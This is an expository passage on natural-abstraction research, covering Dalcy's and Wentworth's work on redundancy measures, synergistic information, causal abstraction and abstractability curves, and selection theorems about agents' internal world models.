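The last step finds a regularity among the states of the previous model, much like the relations between relations that Dalcy later asked for in the dialogue. In this example, the new level is the concept of a count. A person can spot the pattern here, but an automatic method would have to find it in noisy data without knowing what kind of machine to look for. Dalcy mentions one existing reconstruction algorithm, CSSR, and asks what prevents such methods from scaling up. Dalcy also imagines applying them to a region inside a trained network, but expects the resulting model to be unmanageably large.

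Dalcy's impression that almost nobody had developed the hierarchy was a little too pessimistic. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) had recently set out a computational approach to hierarchical emergence, though it uses nested large-scale descriptions of a system and doesn't move up from one class of automaton to the next. A commenter on Wentworth's project update had also already recommended Crutchfield's paper to him, so the link with natural abstraction was not entirely new.

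### Measuring what several variables share

If natural latents are redundant information, it should be possible to measure the redundancy. The three measures in Dalcy's comment on mutual information show why this is difficult with more than two variables. *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) describes total correlation and dual total correlation, which Dalcy calls "bound information", as two classical measures that both reduce to mutual information for a pair of variables. Co-information also reduces to mutual information for a pair. With three variables, the measures can differ, as in the earlier examples of one flip copied three times and of two separate flips with their XOR, a record that is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match.

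If X and Y are independent, their co-information with a third variable Z is −I(X;Y | Z). Dalcy's remark that an independent pair makes co-information zero is therefore correct only if X and Y stay independent given Z. They do if Z is a copy of X. But if X and Y are fair coin flips and Z is their XOR, anyone who knows Z can work out either flip from the other, so the co-information is −1 bit.

Dalcy was still right to distrust the measure. Suppose each of the three variables contains two bits. The first bits are identical, and the second bits are related by XOR and independent of the first. Co-information is then 1 − 1 = 0, even though the variables share a redundant bit. Total correlation and bound information are both 3 bits, so neither distinguishes the redundancy from the XOR relation.

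Dalcy's favourable view of bound information fits natural latents well. Suppose the parts of a system are exactly independent given a latent Λ, and an observer can recover Λ with any one part missing. Each part then has the same uncertainty given Λ as it has given all the other parts. Subtracting those uncertainties from the joint entropy gives the bound information, which therefore equals H(Λ). If each part alone also reveals Λ, the total correlation of n parts is (n − 1) × H(Λ), which explains why total correlation overcounts. Dalcy's comment mentions time series as a use for bound information, but not this connection.

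The XOR example also distinguishes the two versions of the redundancy condition. If an observer has to recover the latent from each part alone, no natural latent exists. Any two of the parts are independent, so only a constant can be recovered from each, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make all three independent. If the observer may use all the parts but one, the complete 2-bit state qualifies, but as a summary it leaves nothing out.

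Bohm, Adami and Hintze argue in *What Is Redundancy?* that researchers routinely confuse two uses of the word "redundancy", one for how different inputs relate to the prediction of an output and the other for overlap in what the inputs contain.

### Is "this is a dog" redundant?

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an introductory post from Wentworth's project, raised a similar difficulty about ordinary objects. The exact state of one atom is consistent with the atom being part of a dog, a cat or an elephant. "This is a dog" therefore looks more like the XOR case than like three copies of a bit. The information is synergistic, meaning that the atoms together determine the answer but each one alone reveals almost nothing. A piece of DNA would reveal the answer, but a precisely engineered nanomachine might have no such part. The position of one appendage could be consistent with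 either extracting resources or travelling.

The commenter considered treating successive moments as the parts of the system. For example, if every frame of a video shows a dog, then "dog" is redundant across frames. But this approach doesn't explain how the dog relates to its atoms, and the commenter thought it wasn't ambitious enough.

Wentworth replied that this was an active topic of research. Requiring every atom to reveal the dog is too strict, but requiring only that the dog be recognisable without any one atom is too weak, since people could still recognise it with far more atoms missing. He wanted a condition in between, such as that people could recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because XOR-like codes can make any 2% of the variables reveal a message while any smaller sample reveals nothing. Such codes need enormous variables,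 so he suggested that limiting the size of the variables might solve the problem, but he gave no proof.

A fixed percentage may also be the wrong kind of rule. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (September 2025) points out that an observer would need far fewer atoms from one continuous region containing DNA than from random places in the body. The post proposes a hierarchy instead. Atoms jointly form features such as a skull or a strand of DNA, and "dog" is redundant across those features, provided the observer already knows the object is an ordinary animal rather than something like a statue.

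To build the hierarchy, the procedure in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* takes every subset of the variables and extracts the information available only from all the variables in that subset together. It adds the results to the original variables and looks for redundancy in the enlarged set. This handles the dog fairly well, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰ subsets, so a practical version would need shortcuts. The procedure also counts some information twice, since adding the XOR of two independent bits gives a 3-bit description of a 2-bit system. The post acknowledges both problems.

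One commenter there suggested defining "dog" as the information redundant across every group of atoms that is enough to identify a dog. This definition is simpler, but it is circular unless there is some independent way to choose the groups. A second commenter thought the theory could ignore synergy and accept approximate results, as condensation does. The post's author doubted this because synergy seemed too major a feature of reality to ignore.

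Dalcy's account of meaning in the dialogue largely avoids the objection. A "dog" node could get its meaning from its relations to skulls, barking and DNA, and those nodes could get theirs from their own relations, without any small part having to reveal the whole. But Wentworth needs redundancy to explain how people who have seen different parts of the world, or different dogs, end up with the same concept. Dalcy's account does not replace that explanation.

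## Dalcy's causal test of whether a system can be abstracted

People use concepts to decide what to do as well as to make predictions. Someone who turns up a thermostat expects the room to get warmer, regardless of the wiring inside the wall. In several notes and posts from 2024, Dalcy judges an abstraction by whether it reliably predicts the effects of such actions, whatever the underlying details. This test is based on causal abstraction, which maps a detailed causal model to a simpler one so that interventions in the two models have matching effects.

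Suppose two switches, each either 0 or 1, control a lamp, and a simpler model replaces them with a single variable, their sum. If the lamp's brightness equals the sum, every way of setting the sum to 1 gives a brightness of 1. But if only the left switch is connected, a sum of 1 gives a brightness of 1 when the left switch is on and 0 when the right one is. The simpler model allows only one prediction for both cases, and the best choice, 0.5, is wrong by 0.5 either way, so the abstraction's approximation error is 0.5.

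### Where causal variables come from

Dalcy's August 2024 post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* began with a puzzle about Discovering Agents, an algorithm that looks for agents by experimenting on a system's variables. In one example, it correctly finds two agents in a machine-learning system where one component chooses actions and another evaluates them, but someone has to supply convenient variables first. The raw system is the whole computation that trained the network, with roughly one variable for every parameter at every training step. Dalcy wanted to know what it means to intervene on an "action" when only those low-level variables are available.

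Dalcy finds a "fairly satisfying answer" in a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues. Their motivating example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. They suppose that LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease. If one diet raises LDL by 20 units and another raises HDL by 20, both raise the total by the same amount but change the risk in opposite directions, so studies of total cholesterol contradict each other. Treating LDL and HDL as separate variables removes the contradiction. Dalcy didn't check the medicine, but the point doesn't depend on it. Total cholesterol could still be a good variable for studying another disease that depends only on the total.

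The formal definition uses structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation and an intervention replaces that equation with a fixed value. Let τ map the values of a low-level model X to those of a high-level model Y, and let ω map interventions on X to interventions on Y. For Y to be an exact transformation of X, every allowed intervention i has to satisfy

P_Y^do(ω(i))(y) = P_X^do(i)({x : τ(x) = y}).

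Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the simpler model. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, the matching high-level interventions must also be related in the same way. Finally, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level implementation, so that "setting" a variable always corresponds to something physically possible.

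The sum passes the test only if the modeller excludes interventions such as turning on the left switch and leaving the right one to chance. That intervention doesn't set the sum to any particular value, so the simpler model has nothing to match it.

An exact transformation can also turn a system without feedback loops into a model that has them. For example, two quantities, a and b, might each move at every time step to half the other's previous value plus 1. This system has no loops because causes always come before effects. Both quantities settle at 2, and a model of only these final values has the equations a = b/2 + 1 and b = a/2 + 1, so each variable depends on the other. The model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. If someone holds a at 4, b settles at 3, as the second equation predicts.

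Dalcy points out that an exact transformation isn't always simpler than the original, which is why Beckers and Halpern proposed three stricter definitions of abstraction. The test also grounds a model only in another model, which then needs grounding itself. Dalcy admits that this "feels like turtles all the way down", but expects the process to stop at a model people already trust, such as physics or the computation a machine runs.

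One commenter on *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* was working on the same question with Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald, one of the 2017 paper's lead authors, and said their preprint certainly didn't answer it. The comments also include the broader objection that a statement of the form "if X were the case" covers many possible worlds, with no principled way to weight them. Exact consistency avoids this problem by requiring all the worlds to agree. When they disagree, measuring the error requires either choosing weights or using the worst case.

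### The abstractability curve

In a short note, Dalcy uses approximation error to define how abstractable a whole system is. The method is to find the causal abstraction with the smallest error for each number of high-level variables, then plot that error against the number of variables. A lower curve means the system is more abstractable.

For example, a machine's left and right sides might each have two switches and a lamp, with each lamp's brightness equal to the number of switches on its side that are on. If every high-level variable has to be a sum of switches, then with only one variable, the prediction for at least one lamp can be off by 1. If the sum of all four switches is 2, for instance, the left lamp's brightness could be 0, 1 or 2. With two sums, one for each side, the error is zero, so a third sum can't improve the predictions.

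Dalcy conjectures that natural systems have similar jumps at their natural modules. In a physical model of two interacting groups of two people, it seems natural to use two variables, one for each group, or four, one for each person. Using three seems unnatural, and the extra variable might have almost no effect. The curve would then be nearly flat between two and three variables and drop at four.

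Dalcy also points out a flaw in the definition. A single variable can record the state of every low-level variable. In the machine above, a variable with 16 values, one for each combination of switches, predicts both lamps perfectly. Unless something rules out such variables, the error is zero for every system, so the curve can't show which systems can be abstracted.

The simplest repair Dalcy considers is to limit how many values a variable can take. Alternatively, the horizontal axis could show a measure of complexity that increases with both the number of variables and the number of values. Counting bits would not be enough, because the machine's two sums, with three values each, take exactly as many bits as a single nine-value variable that packs them together. But the packed version needs more complicated equations. Each lamp needs a table with nine rows, or 18 in total, whereas with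 separate sums each lamp needs only three, or six in total. Counting the numbers needed to specify the equations would therefore favour the separate modules.

Dalcy's third idea goes in roughly this direction. It requires the detailed and simple models to make similar predictions about one chosen variable, so that statistical methods for comparing models apply. The complexity measure could then be the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which is lower when many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Dalcy writes, "I don't know if this makes sense."

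The eventual goal is a selection theorem showing that certain pressures push the curve down. Dalcy's examples are a requirement to perform well under changing objectives and a penalty for each connection between parts. This is plausible, since a system whose goals keep changing benefits from parts it can adjust separately. But Dalcy doesn't know how to prove such a theorem, and says only that the note "gets closer to a well-defined mathematical problem".

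Even a proof would support only part of Wentworth's hypothesis. A low curve means a good summary exists, but different minds may not choose the same one. For example, if the machine's high-level model can have only one variable, the left sum and the right sum are equally accurate, although they have nothing in common.

### Behaviour and internal structure

Wentworth's convergence claim is about what goes on inside minds. In October 2024, Dalcy asked what kind of proof could establish such a claim, and concluded that most of the familiar selection theorems show only how an agent behaves. Coherence theorems, for example, show that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising some utility function, but they don't show that it computes this function.

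The good regulator theorem has the same limitation. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning the two have matching structures. Dalcy uses a more careful version, in which the regulator makes an outcome as predictable as possible without adding unnecessary randomness. Its actions then depend only on the system's state, even if it observes something other than that state. Suppose a heating controller receives one of four weather codes, two of which mean the room will be mild and two that it will be cold. A good controller supplies the same heat for codes with the same meaning, so its output depends only on the state of the room. But a four-row table that lists a heat setting for each code would do this without any part that represents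 the room.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth gets a stronger result by adding a bottleneck. The regulator observes the world and stores something in memory. It then learns which of many games it is playing, and has to act using only the memory and the game. If the regulator plays optimally and stores no more than it needs, then for a rich enough set of games the memory must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the observations.

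The earlier example of a bag with two biased coins shows why. A player draws a coin, watches ten flips and then bets on which coin it is, at odds announced only after the flips. There are 1,024 possible sequences of flips, but the probability of each coin depends only on the number of heads, so the memory needs to distinguish just 11 cases. If it merged any two cases, the player would bet wrongly at some odds.

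Dalcy counts this "gooder regulator theorem" as a result about structure, because the memory is part of the agent and the agent's actions depend on it. In an earlier note, Dalcy called it a black-box statement about inputs and outputs. The later view seems better. But Wentworth assumes that the memory exists, and a scrambled version of the probabilities would satisfy the theorem equally well.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* is closer to Dalcy's interest in interventions. In a December 2024 post, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, Dalcy calls the paper's main result the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem". If an agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions after various interventions on its environment, an experimenter can reconstruct the environment's causal structure from what the agent would do in each case.

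In a simplified version, an agent loses 1 point of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, so it should carry one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. An experimenter tells the agent that a device will prevent rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent stops carrying an umbrella once q passes 0.5, it must be treating the normal chance of rain as 50%, since half of that is 25%. The experimenter can work backward from the agent's payoff, using similar tests on other variables to learn how they affect one another. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

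The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables in the model, such as classifying an image. Richens and Everitt think this restriction is mainly there to simplify the proofs.

Dalcy initially praised the paper for "talking about the internal structure of agents", but was more critical in the October note. There, Dalcy accepts that the agent must contain something equivalent to the causal model, since the experimenter can extract one from its choices. But the agent might not use any such model to make those choices. For example, an enormous table listing the best action after every intervention would pass all the experimenter's tests.

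Dalcy thinks the problem is that these theorems represent the agent as a single node, which leaves no internal structure to prove anything about. Dalcy proposes instead to represent the agent as an unknown causal graph, with some nodes as inputs and outputs, connected to another graph for the rest of the world. The theorem would be that any nearly optimal agent has an internal graph that is a causal abstraction of the world's graph. The approximation error should be lowest near the agent's inputs, outputs and utility, and increase further away.

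This theorem would answer the complaint, because changing the part of the agent that represents rain would have to affect the rest of its model the way rain affects the world. Dalcy calls it a "5-minute attempt". As stated, the theorem is probably false, because the enormous table is also a causal graph with excellent performance. The theorem needs an assumption that excludes the table.

Several replies discuss what that assumption might be. One commenter suggested limiting the length of the agent's program. Very few programs of a given length behave like an ideal agent, so if one does and is only slightly longer than the ideal agent's program, it is probably a small variation on that program. The commenter admitted that the argument needed "like 200 pages of clarification". Another suggestion was to prove a result about behaviour first, then add a structural assumption and derive the structure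 separately. The main difficulty with this approach is ruling out other, equally simple structures that produce the same behaviour.

The claim in a third reply, based on computational mechanics, was that any agent that predicts a sequence optimally must contain the ideal observer's changing beliefs about the hidden states. This too seems to require a limit on memory or size, because a table that maps every possible history to the right forecast would also predict optimally. Another participant tagged Jeremy Gillen, who said he hadn't thought much about theorems of this kind but favoured making more assumptions. He thought people often declared things impossible because they had ignored useful structure in the problem, but warned that it was easy to oversimplify.

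Nayebi later made some progress in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which starts from a similar complaint that classical results show agents can use world models but not that they must. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance, must have a world model, a belief-like memory and a form of modularity based on information. Under a mixture of tasks, it must also have lasting internal variables that track which regime it is in. This is close to what Dalcy wanted, but a theorem about the information an agent must hold is weaker than one about how its parts affect each other.

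Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite approach in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proving that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, though that model may be trivial. This explains how simple devices can regulate well with no apparent model, and supports Dalcy's point that good behaviour alone establishes little about structure.

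Dalcy has remained interested in the problem. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, which thanks Dalcy for comments on a draft, considers whether a result from control theory could serve as a selection theorem about structure. In a 2025 note on singular learning theory, Dalcy describes how symmetry in the data can produce symmetry in a network's parameters. For example, if shifting every colour slightly doesn't change the statistics of the images, and the network can reproduce that shift by adjusting its parameters, then many parameter settings make the same predictions. Singular learning theory favours such settings, which might help explain why trained networks come to reflect the structure of their data. Dalcy calls this a toy example, and it doesn't prove the theorem proposed in 2024.

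### Dependence and intervention

Wentworth's conditions for a natural latent concern statistical dependence, whereas Dalcy's test concerns interventions. This difference matters because dependence doesn't always reveal causation. Dalcy's other August 2024 post, *Why do Minimal Bayes Nets often correspond to Causal Models of Reality?*, is about why it sometimes does.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, argues that people can recover causal structure from observations under two assumptions. Minimality means choosing the least flexible Bayes net that can still reproduce the data. Stability means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the net, not from effects that happen to cancel out. Dalcy found both assumptions reasonable but didn't see why the resulting arrows should predict the effects of interventions. Pearl suggests that people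 may have shaped their language, and so their choice of variables, to make this work. Dalcy found this explanation "pretty unsatisfying".

Dalcy's November 2024 note, *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*, contains a partial answer. If a structural causal model generates the data, its graph implies a pattern of independencies that an observer can look for. One reader objected that a chain from A to B to C has the same independencies as the reversed chain. Dalcy replied that some other patterns do determine the arrows' directions. Suppose rain and a sprinkler independently make the grass wet. The two are unrelated, but once someone sees wet grass, learning that it hasn't rained makes the sprinkler more likely. Only a graph with arrows from both causes into "wet grass" has exactly this pattern.

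The answer is partial because it assumes that a causal model generated the data. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) explains that observations generally can't answer questions about interventions without extra assumptions. Minimality alone is not enough, as *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* shows. In its example, a standard procedure processes "wet" first and "rain" last, so it can never draw an arrow from rain to wet.

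Stability can fail too. In the earlier example of two fair coin flips and a record of whether they match, any two of the three are independent, so the data fit equally well whichever one is treated as the effect of the other two. Coins that land heads 60% and 70% of the time would remove the ambiguity. Dalcy defends stability by arguing that exact cancellation is unlikely, but a good regulator works by producing it. If a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20°C, the indoor temperature isn't correlated with the outdoor temperature, even though cold weather cools the room. Stability is therefore least safe to assume for the kinds of system that selection theorems are about.

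Suppose only the left switch of the two-switch lamp is connected, but the user always flips both switches together. The sum then predicts the brightness perfectly, and the switches' shared position is an exact natural latent for the pair, since either switch reveals it. But if someone turns on only the right switch, the lamp stays off. Dalcy's causal test detects this immediately, even though it could never show up in records of normal use.

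Wentworth's approach has its own advantages. An observer can check his conditions without a detailed causal model or the ability to intervene, which matters for concepts such as "galaxy". The translation theorem also gives conditions under which two agents' latents must match. Causal consistency alone doesn't guarantee a match, as the tie between the left and right sums shows.

Wentworth had also worked on causal abstraction, and Dalcy doesn't present the causal test as a correction to him. Wentworth's *Causal Abstraction Toy Model* replaces sensor measurements with their average and examines which counterfactual questions still get the right answer. His *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* reviews Beckers and Halpern's proposals. A researcher could use the two methods together by finding a candidate natural latent in observations, then changing the underlying details in different ways to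 see whether the latent's effects stay the same.
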